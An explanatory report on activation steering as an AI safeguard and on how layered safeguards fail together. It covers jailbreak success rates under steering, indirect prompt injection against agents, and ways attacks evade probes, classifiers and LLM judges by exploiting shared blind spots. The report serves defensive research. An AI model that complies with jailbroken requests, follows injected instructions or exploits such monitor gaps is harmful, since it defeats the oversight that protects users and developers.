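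| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned repair also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that Li and Kasneci had left out of training, and the vectors kept most or all of their intended effect. Much of the damage is therefore avoidable, at least on average and for a developer who knows to look for it. Llama, the safest of the three models before steering, was still slightly less safe after the repair than without steering.

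### Rescue and spoilage

A safe model has little to gain from steering and a lot to lose. Suppose a model fails on a share $b$ of harmful requests. Steering rescues a share $r$ of those failures and spoils a share $s$ of the answers that were safe. The new failure rate is

$$b' = b(1-r) + (1-b)s$$

A steering vector can correct a large share of a model's unsafe answers, turn only a small share of its safe answers unsafe, and still make the model less safe, because the model gives many more safe answers than unsafe ones. For example, suppose a model fails on 4% of harmful requests, and a vector corrects half of those failures but makes 3% of the safe answers unsafe. The corrections lower the failure rate to 2%, but the new failures among the other 96% of requests add 2.88 percentage points, so the failure rate rises to 4.88%.

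Steering breaks even when the rescued failures equal the spoiled answers, $br = (1-b)s$, so the most spoilage a model can bear is

$$s^{*} = \frac{rb}{1-b}$$

In the example this is about 2.1%. It shrinks almost in proportion to the model's own failure rate:

| Failure rate without steering | Break-even spoilage if steering rescues half of failures | If it rescues all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 67% |
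| 10% | 5.6% | 11% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The unsteered models in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had no failures to correct, so steering could only add failures, and it did so on 4.6% of harmful requests. A vector that made 4.6% of safe responses unsafe and corrected half of all failures would lower the failure rate only in a model that was already failing on more than 8.4% of harmful requests.

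The same vector can therefore make a model safer under attack but less safe when there is no attack. If a jailbreak succeeds half the time, steering has many unsafe answers to correct and fewer safe ones to make unsafe. A well-trained model nearly always refuses plain harmful requests, so there are few unsafe answers to correct and many refusals that steering could undo. The formula also covers only the model's own answers, and steering could do further harm by misleading a checker that reads the altered activations.

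Small test sets cannot show whether steering makes an already safe model less safe. If a developer steers 100 safe answers and none turns harmful, the true spoilage rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which is above the break-even point for a model that fails 4% of the time. If a model fails on one request in a thousand and steering rescues half of those failures, the developer would need to steer about 6,000 safe answers without spoiling any to show that the spoilage rate is below break-even.

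### Vectors built for safety

An obvious objection is that most of these vectors had nothing to do with safety. A vector built to make a model safer should correct more unsafe responses and cause fewer new ones.

Steering a model toward a good trait can still make it less safe. One of Li and Kasneci's three traits was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, which many safety researchers consider desirable. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corrigibility vector raised the attack success rate by 18 percentage points. *Steering Externalities* (2026) also reports increases from vectors for truthfulness, better reasoning and structured output, with rates reaching over 80% on standard benchmarks. It attributes the increases to a change in the first few tokens of the answer, where steering makes the usual refusal openings less likely. However, none of these vectors was meant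 to stop harmful answers.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested vectors meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and took explicit steps to protect refusals of harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a mean-difference vector lowered the safety score on plain harmful requests from 97% to 93%, a drop too small to be statistically significant. On harmful requests with jailbreaks added, it lowered the score from 55% to 27%. Another of the five methods removed the overlap with the model's genuine refusal direction in advance, but the score still fell to 30%. All five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request closer to those of harmless ones, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to disguised harmful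 ones.

A vector built to cause refusals is the fairest test of the reply. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) added a plain refusal vector to Llama-3.1-8B and tried seven kinds of jailbreak. The share of attacks that failed rose from 48% to 100%, but only because the model refused almost everything. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share it answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%. Adding a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B also blocked every attack, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%.

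Developers have tried to soften this trade-off, but their changes can bring spoilage back. Sheng and colleagues tested an earlier method, Jailbreak Antidote, which refines the refusal vector so that it disturbs harmless requests less. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average share of blocked attacks from 20.6% to 47.1%, but against one family of jailbreaks the share fell from 71% to 5%. To produce that fall, the method must have spoiled at least about 93% of the answers that were safe without it. The reversal did not occur in the other two models, and Sheng and colleagues developed a rival method, so the result may not be typical.

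With conditional steering, Llama still answered 90% of the XSTest questions in the same tests, but its scores on both mathematics benchmarks fell to zero. Sheng and colleagues think the condition misclassified mathematics problems as malicious prompts.

In the other studies, too, steering that lowered attack success made models refuse more benign requests. One of Li and colleagues' vectors, for opposing LGBTQ rights, pointed along the refusal direction. It lowered attack success and sharply raised refusals of benign requests. Li and Kasneci's repaired corrigibility vector left Llama's attack success 1.6 points above the unsteered rate when both of their conditions were in place. Without the conditions, attack success fell to 0.7 points below the unsteered rate, but refusals of benign requests rose by 50 points.

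AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, is the best evidence that a developer can avoid most of this cost. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a push from the current activation:

$$a' = a + \lambda\,\Delta a$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. AlphaSteer fits the matrix to examples of both kinds of prompt so that $\Delta a$ is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal direction for malicious ones. With AlphaSteer, Llama blocked 92% of attacks on average and still answered 91.2% of the XSTest questions. All three models that Sheng and colleagues tested became safer against all seven kinds of jailbreak.

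That is a real gain, but the models had at most 9 billion parameters and failed on more than half of the attacks before steering. With failure rates that high, a vector can make many safe answers unsafe and still reduce the total number of failures. Sheng and colleagues measured the safety gain on jailbreaks because current models already refuse plain harmful questions. Steering could undo those refusals, so a developer would have to test them separately before concluding that AlphaSteer makes a model safer overall.

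## How much risk does a second, unreliable safeguard remove?

In the tests on Llama, AlphaSteer let through 8% of attacks. How much that matters in a deployed system depends on how many of those attacks the other safeguards stop. Reliability engineers worked out the mathematics for redundant computer programs in the 1980s, and it applies to AI safeguards with few changes.

### Joint failure and covariance

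A system might have two safeguards, a text classifier that reads each request and a steering vector meant to make the model refuse. If the model would comply with every request without steering, then steering cannot undo any refusals, and harm occurs only if the classifier misses a harmful request and steering also fails.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier fails on demand $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the probability that steering fails on it. For a fixed demand, the remaining randomness comes from sources such as token sampling. Assume that this randomness affects the two safeguards independently. Then the probability that both fail on $x$ is $f(x)\,g(x)$, and the system's failure rate is the average of this product over all demands, $E[fg]$.

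It is tempting to multiply the two average failure rates, $\bar f$ and $\bar g$, instead. To see what this leaves out, write each probability as its average plus a deviation:

$$f(x)\,g(x) = \big(\bar f + (f(x)-\bar f)\big)\big(\bar g + (g(x)-\bar g)\big)$$

Multiplying out gives four terms. Two of them contain a single deviation, and these average to zero because deviations from an average always do. The other two give

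$$E[fg] = \bar f\,\bar g + E\big[(f-\bar f)(g-\bar g)\big]$$

The last term is the covariance of $f$ and $g$. It is positive if the safeguards tend to fail on the same demands and negative if each tends to work where the other fails. It is zero if either safeguard is equally reliable on every demand.

Two safeguards can fail together at a higher rate than the product of their average failure rates, even if they fail independently on each request. A request that the classifier misses is more likely to be a difficult one, and it may be difficult for steering too.

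### Same average, different value

Suppose 90% of demands are of type A, such as plainly worded harmful requests, and 10% are of type B, such as requests written in a cipher. The classifier misses 2% of type A and 50% of type B, or 6.8% overall. Steering fails on 19% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a joint failure rate of 1.29%, which would mean steering cuts the risk by a factor of 5.3.

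The true figure depends on where steering fails. If it fails on 10% of type A and all of type B, the joint failure rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.50 \times 1.00 = 5.18\%$$

If it fails on 20% of type A and 10% of type B, the rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.86\%$$

| Where steering fails | Average failure rate of steering | Covariance | Both safeguards fail | Steering cuts risk by a factor of |
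|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of A, 100% of B | 19% | +3.89 points | 5.18% | 1.3 |
| 20% of A, 10% of B | 19% | −0.43 points | 0.86% | 7.9 |
| Equally often on A and B | 19% | 0 | 1.29% | 5.3 |

The two vectors in the first two rows have the same average failure rate, but one leaves six times as much risk as the other. The reason is that type B makes up only 10% of demands but 74% of the requests that the classifier misses. Steering can only reduce risk on those missed requests, and its failure rate there is

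$$\frac{E[fg]}{\bar f}$$

This is 76% for the vector in the first row and 13% for the one in the second. To find out what steering adds to this classifier, a developer should test steering on requests that the classifier misses, because a test on all requests would give 19% for both vectors.

A vector with a lower average failure rate can still leave a higher joint failure rate. One that failed on 1% of type A demands and 91% of type B demands would have an average failure rate of only 10%, but the joint failure rate would be 4.57%. The vector that fails on 19% of demands, mostly of type A, would be a much better choice.

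### When attackers choose the demands

These figures assume that one request in ten is of type B. An attacker who notices that ciphers work can send only type B requests, and the classifier then misses half of them. The vector that always fails on type B stops none of the missed requests, so the system still fails half the time. The vector that fails on 10% of type B cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 5%, but that is still nearly six times the rate on the original mix.

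With only one type left, there is no covariance between types, but the risk has gone up. Both a measured covariance and any risk reduction calculated from it describe two safeguards on a particular mix of demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the same point about a program's reliability, which can vary considerably from one user or installation to another.

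Testing each type of demand separately helps, but it can miss overlap within a type. The calculation for type B assumed that steering is as likely to fail on a request that the classifier misses as on one that it catches. If, within type B, steering failed only on requests that the classifier misses, both safeguards would fail on 10% of type B instead of 5%, and the overall figure would rise from 0.86% to 1.36%.

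Littlewood and colleagues expect overlap of this kind, because similar demands tend to cause similar problems for different designs. They suggest that a regulator should treat the figure calculated type by type as the lowest failure rate a developer may claim without further evidence, which is 0.86% in the example.

### Independent programmers, dependent failures

The theory grew out of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. They first proposed the method in 1978, and interest has revived because language models have made programs much cheaper to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

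Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work is not enough. They imagined drawing programmers at random from a large population and let $\theta(x)$ be the share of that population whose programs fail on input $x$. Two programs drawn this way have the same expected difficulty on each input, so $f$ and $g$ are both equal to $\theta$, and the covariance becomes a variance:

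$$E[\theta^2] = \bar\theta^{\,2} + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

A variance is never negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated the result with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other.

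When failures are rare, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of adding more of them. Eckhardt and Lee calculated what would happen if programs failed on 0.02% of inputs on average, with the failures concentrated on about 1% of inputs. A vote among five programs would reduce failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs instead of five. They assumed how difficulty was distributed across inputs because nobody had measured it, so these numbers show only how large the error could be.

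In the classifier example, this would mean adding a second classifier with the same weaknesses as the first. Each would miss 6.8% of demands on average. Multiplying the two averages would give a joint failure rate of 0.46%, but the true rate would be 2.54%, more than five times as high.

Steering and classifiers work in different ways, so they better fit the more general theory in Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). In this theory, teams can use different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The formula then contains a covariance, as it does for $f$ and $g$. This covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independence implies.

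A negative covariance is possible in practice, but the evidence for it is thin. A review by Littlewood and colleagues reports that Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment on planting errors in programs, but describes the experiment as rather contrived. Data from a more realistic experiment showed a positive correlation. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

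Using different methods is still sensible because it usually reduces the covariance. Airbus required different methods for the A320's flight-control software. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 because keeping them separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

Later development can also make safeguards more alike. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004), Popov and Littlewood studied how debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if a company tuned its classifier and its steering vector on the same known attacks. Both would get better at stopping those attacks, but they might still fail on the same new ones.

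### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the more realistic experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification, working alone. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

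Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 inputs with shared failures. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it.

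Some of the shared failures had simple causes. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame shared teaching, because the faults that caused common failures affected programs from both universities.

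Their counts also show that a program's average failure rate reveals little about its value as a backup. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. The table pairs it with each of four programs from Irvine, in a hypothetical system that fails only when both programs fail.

| Backup program | Its own failures | Shared failures if independent | Actual shared failures | Cut in program 8's failures |
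|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 115 | 0.04 | 0 | All prevented |
| 20 | 936 | 0.3 | 323 | None prevented |
| 22 | 9,656 | 3.1 | 36 | By a factor of 9.0 |
| 25 | 97 | 0.03 | 94 | By a factor of 3.4 |

Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 and failed about a hundred times as often as program 25, yet it would have been the better backup. Program 20 worked on more than 99.9% of inputs but would have prevented none of program 8's failures, because it failed on all the same inputs. Similarly, an unreliable steering vector could add more protection to a stack of safeguards than a reliable one, which might add none.

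Redundancy still helped on average. The same researchers later reported that a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly one input in a million. Littlewood and colleagues add that the results varied widely and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

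### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson's experiment had used a casual programming process with too little testing, and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

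In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and those failures affect a voting system whether or not the faults are identical. None of the UCLA experiments had tested whether failures were independent.

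The best support for their answer came from a separate experiment that NASA led, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Students at four universities wrote 20 programs, using a development process close to the one UCLA recommended. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. The failures were again dependent, but a vote of three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%, so redundancy again had a large benefit.

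The reply is convincing on independence, which was all that Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. They acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications, and the programs were short and written by students. The experiment does show that a developer cannot assume safeguards fail independently just because different people built them separately. It does not show how strongly the failures of AI safeguards overlap.

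### Measuring two safeguards together

Testing the whole system avoids the need to assume independence, and it is practical if the system fails fairly often. At a joint failure rate of 0.86%, 10,000 representative demands would produce about 86 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

Lower failure rates are much harder to establish. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an assessor needs about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in a thousand. A rate of one in ten thousand requires about 46,000 demands, and engineers completed a test of that size for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Direct testing is impossible at the failure rates required of life-critical systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,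 conclude that experiments also cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at those rates.

Multiplying failure rates is most tempting when a company wants to claim a very low joint rate, because it cannot test for one directly. But a small covariance also distorts the estimate most when the product is very low. A covariance of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters if the average failure rates multiply to 1.29%, but if they multiply to one in a million, it makes the true joint rate about a thousand times higher than the estimate.

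### The beta-factor model

Engineers who can't measure joint failures often use a simpler approximation, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed share $\beta$ of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the redundant components at once. For two components that each fail with probability $q$, the joint failure rate is

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

The first term covers common-cause failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With two similar classifiers that each miss 6.8% of demands and $\beta = 0.1$, the result is

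$$0.1 \times 0.068 + (0.9 \times 0.068)^2 = 1.05\%$$

This is more than twice the 0.46% that independence implies. A second component of the same kind has limited value because the joint rate cannot fall below $\beta q$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second component cuts the risk by a factor of ten at most.

The value of 0.1 comes from nuclear safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends it for preliminary screening in *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) and calls it presumably conservative. Most safety assessments completed shortly before the guide appeared had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage. The agency's advice draws on experience with pumps, valves and diesel generators, and AI safeguards have no comparable record. For two classifiers with the weaknesses in the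 earlier example, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.34 to give the true figure of 2.54%.

The model fits a combination of steering and a classifier less well than a combination of two classifiers. It assumes that the components are alike and equally reliable, and it cannot represent a negative covariance. It also treats $\beta$ as fixed, although an attacker who concentrates on shared weaknesses would raise it.

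The engineering literature helps AI developers more with finding common causes of failure than with choosing a number. In the lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the property that exposes several components to that cause. Coupling factors can be found by looking for similarities between components, such as the same design, software, staff or environment. The IAEA guide normally treats fully diverse components as free of common-cause failures, but warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. Steering and a probe on the same model are an obvious case of this, because both depend on that model's activations.

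### What variable efficacy implies

Variation between inputs makes steering less valuable only if steering fails more often on the inputs where the other safeguards also fail more often. If the classifier missed 6.8% of every type of demand, the joint failure rate would be 1.29% however steering's failures were distributed across those types. If any one safeguard can stop the harm, adding another cannot increase the failure rate as long as it leaves the others unchanged, because $f(x)\,g(x)$ is never larger than $f(x)$.

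Steering may undo some of the refusals a model already makes, but a lost refusal causes harm only if the classifier also misses the request. Suppose that, without steering, the model answers 10% of type A requests and 60% of type B requests harmfully. The classifier and the mix of requests are the same as before, and the developer is choosing between two steering vectors.

| | Harmful answers on A | Harmful answers on B | Model alone fails | Model and classifier both fail |
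|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10% | 60% | 15.0% | 3.18% |
| Vector 1 | 15% | 40% | 17.5% | 2.27% |
| Vector 2 | 5% | 80% | 12.5% | 4.09% |

Vector 1 makes the model itself less safe, but it makes the whole system of model and classifier safer. It adds failures on type A requests, of which the classifier catches 98%, and removes failures on type B requests, of which the classifier catches only half. Vector 2 does the reverse. A developer who tested the model without the classifier would choose vector 2 and make the system less safe. Vector 1 would still be the better choice if attackers sent only type B requests. The system would then fail on 20% of requests with vector 1, 30% without steering and 40% with vector 2.

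That ranking depends on the classifier. Suppose the company replaces it with one that handles ciphers well but is worse at plain requests, missing 10% of type A and 2% of type B. On the original mix of demands, the system now fails 1.02% of the time without steering, 1.43% with vector 1 and 0.61% with vector 2. Vector 1, which made the system safer with the old classifier, now makes it less safe. The company would therefore need to retest steering whenever it replaced another safeguard.

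## Do steering and other safeguards fail on the same inputs?

Nobody has published a sound measurement of how often steering and another safeguard fail on the same inputs. The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies of joint failure among other safeguards, and a third that tested steering and several rival defences on the same cases. A developer can also look for causes that would make two safeguards fail together, which engineers call coupling factors.

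### Causes that steering may share with other safeguards

Steering, refusal training and probes all depend on the same model's activations. If the model handles the language of a harmful request poorly, its activations may look much like those for a harmless one. The model may then fail to refuse, a probe has little to detect, and conditional steering may never switch on. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreaks can have a similar effect. Steering that is always on still acts on such requests, but its effect may be too weak.

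Two safeguards can also fail on the same inputs because they share training examples, as when a company tunes a classifier and a steering vector on the same known attacks. Safeguards trained on similar data can still behave differently, however. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes and external classifiers, which are separate language models, on the same kind of data for Anthropic. The scores of a probe and an external classifier were less correlated than the scores of two external classifiers. Combining a probe with a classifier improved performance.

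A developer can even use one direction for both jobs, as a steering vector and as a probe that measures how far an activation lies along it. A poor estimate of the direction then weakens both. Steering also changes what the probe reads. If a probe scores an activation as $w \cdot a$, adding $m\,v$ at the same layer changes the score to

$$w \cdot a + m\,(w \cdot v)$$

The last term is zero only if the probe's direction and the steering vector are at right angles.

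In June 2026, *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that a probe on the first few tokens of the response was nearly orthogonal to the refusal vector, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.04 in six of seven models. In November, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Even a correct result would have been weak evidence that steering and the probe fail on different inputs, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal, and an input that misleads the model can defeat safeguards that use unrelated directions.

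Mitra also argues on theoretical grounds, independently of those experiments, that defences which act only when an activation looks suspicious at a particular layer will miss any attack that makes the activation look benign there. This is nearly true by definition, but it applies to conditional steering, AlphaSteer and steering that a probe switches on, so a developer who combines two of these may leave the same gap open.

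Unfamiliar inputs are the broadest shared cause of failure. Developers fit steering vectors, probes and classifiers to attacks they already know about, so a new kind of attack may be unlike those used to fit all three.

| Safeguard | Causes of failure it may share with steering |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's activations, training examples, unfamiliar inputs |
| Probe on the same model | All of the above, and possibly the direction itself |
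| Text classifier in a separate model | Training examples, unfamiliar inputs |
| Human review | Unfamiliar inputs, and failures of whatever selects cases for review |
| Fixed rules on an agent's actions | Examples, if the rule writers worked from the same known attacks |
| Access controls | None |

Access controls share none of these causes of failure because they check who is asking. A person without permission can't get access however they word the request, although the controls don't prevent misuse by people who have permission. Fixed limits on what an agent may do share almost none of the causes, since a rule against deleting a database works the same way whatever led the agent to try.

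### Seven safeguards around one model

To measure overlap directly, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model. They chose a model with weak safety training on purpose, because a safeguard has to fail sometimes before anyone can study when it fails. None of the seven was steering:

- a filter that blocks text the model finds improbable
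- a simple statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and responses
- a probe at a middle layer
- a probe at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a response from the majority

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran an automated search for prompts that would get harmful answers to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They attacked each safeguard separately and repeated the whole process three times. For each pair of safeguards, they compared which requests the attack had succeeded on. Their measure, $\varphi$, is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which is the covariance from the earlier formula rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It is 0 if two safeguards fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same requests.

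Seven safeguards make 21 pairs. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation between failures ($\varphi$) ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like strong evidence that these safeguards fail on the same inputs. The six pairs with the guard model scored between 0.014 and 0.110, but the guard model let through only 3% of attacks, so there were few failures to correlate.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

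Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search three times against the model with no safeguard. The correlations between those runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620, and safeguards cannot have caused them. Only five of the fifteen pairs had a correlation above that average, by at most 0.026. The typical uncertainty interval for a pair was 0.343 wide, so the experiment could not distinguish any pair from two runs without safeguards.

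The correlation arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Without safeguards, the search succeeded on about 74 of the 100 requests. If success were independent between runs, the search would succeed on about 55 requests in both of two runs. A correlation of 0.62 corresponds to about 67. If a developer added one useless safeguard before the first run and another before the second, the correlation would still be about 0.62. Someone who saw only that number might wrongly conclude that the two safeguards share a blind spot.

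When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily the bare model answered each request, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards are still not independent. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, separately written programs fail together because inputs vary in difficulty, and a company estimating its risk has to include that variation. But a company choosing between two safeguards needs to know which one overlaps less with those it already has, and the difficulty of the requests doesn't help with that choice.

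Another limitation of the separate attacks was that the search tailored prompts to each safeguard, whereas a deployed stack applies all its safeguards to the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven safeguards left the model's response unchanged on almost all the prompts. Without the bare model for comparison, an analyst could have concluded that these four shared a weakness, when in fact they were inactive.

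Finally, they attacked the safeguards as one system. With the guard model left out, the other six together let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with 64.7% for the best of the six alone. Multiplying the six failure rates would give about 14%, which is far too low because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts those refusals six times.

A more careful prediction counts only the requests on which all six had failed separately. It gives 47.3%, which is still too low. On Llama 2-7B-Chat, which refuses more readily, the same method predicted 1.3%, but the combined stack let through 6.3%.

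The safeguards also interfered with one another. With all seven in place, the model refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the system prompt and the aggregator, which change how the model generates its response and therefore what the probes read. Steering alters activations directly, so adding it to a stack with probes will probably cause similar interference.

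### Rules and language models as gates for agents

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a much clearer difference between pairs of safeguards. The study tested five gates, which check an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, before it happens. One gate was a set of 174 hand-written text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Each gate checked the same 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which it should have blocked.

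Yang converts each joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers. If two gates miss a share $P$ of dangerous actions together, and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

Two gates that fail independently score 2. If they overlap as much as their separate miss rates allow, they score 1 or slightly more.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both | Equivalent layers |
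|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |

The second judge is as accurate as the first but adds only about a third of a layer. The pattern held for the other pairs. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09.

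Changing the vendor hardly helped, as a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, and the OpenAI judge were together equivalent to 1.26 layers. Better accuracy did not guarantee better protection either. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Yang detected no correlation between the failures of rules and judges, but does not claim that they fail independently. A planned test to establish independence failed, and the data could not rule out a moderate overlap. On another team's dataset, where every gate missed most of the dangerous actions, the failures of rules and judges were about midway between full overlap and independence. Even safeguards that fail independently can each miss many dangerous actions. The rules missed 52.9% of them in one collection that their writers had not designed them for.

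Nobody tried to defeat the gates in these tests, so the results cover ordinary mistakes, not attacks. They fit the analysis of common causes, since the rules, which involve no model and no training, overlapped least with the judges. The same reasoning suggests that rules on an agent's actions would back up steering better than a probe on the same model would, but Yang did not test steering.

### Errors that different language models share

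The overlap between judges also appears among language models more broadly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on public benchmarks, with 349 models in the largest dataset, and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test.

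A safeguard that reads activations may not avoid this problem, even though two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models, judge the same factual claims, and counted how often both accepted a false one. Both did so for 13.3% of false claims in their written answers, and for 9.1% when judged by probes on their activations. The rate fell only because the probes made fewer errors. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers.

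Gorbett and Yang each found little benefit from combining models from different developers. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as the correlation, and lower accuracy in the second model can cancel the benefit of its being more different.

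Judging factual claims is very different from resisting attacks, so these percentages do not apply to a safeguard stack. They are still a reason for developers to doubt that a steered model and a classifier bought from another company will have unrelated failures.

### Steering and other defences on the same cases

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether steering fails on the same inputs as other safeguards. It studies indirect prompt injection, in which an agent retrieves a web page or email that contains an attacker's instructions and follows them. CounterSteer finds a direction linked to treating text as instructions and subtracts it from the activations of all retrieved text. Russinovich compared it with filters, protective prompts and a fine-tuned defence called SecAlign on the same 180 test cases.

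In 36 of those cases, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in the retrieved material, so the attacker's text carried the user's authority. In one comparison on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, 62 attacks succeeded without a defence, 12 with steering and nine with SecAlign. All 12 and all nine were among those 36 cases, so the two methods shared a weakness even though one steers the model at run time and the other retrains it. Russinovich does not report how many attacks succeeded against both, so the rate at which both fail could be anything from zero to 5%.

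The results for a filter are more encouraging. In a separate comparison, PromptGuard-2, a classifier that screens retrieved text, let through 21 attacks among 140 cases in which the user had not delegated authority. Steering let through none of the 140, so the two defences never failed on the same case. Steering would have stopped the 21 attacks that the filter missed, provided that running them together did not change how either worked.

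Steering complemented other safeguards less well against attacks that change a detail in an otherwise legitimate action. Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the attack on each of 18 such cases and counted a case as a failure of the defence if any wording worked.

| Defence | Cases lost out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Marking retrieved text as untrusted in the prompt | 18 |
| CachePrune, which removes parts of the model's stored internal state | 17 |
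| CounterSteer | 13 |
| SecAlign | 1 |

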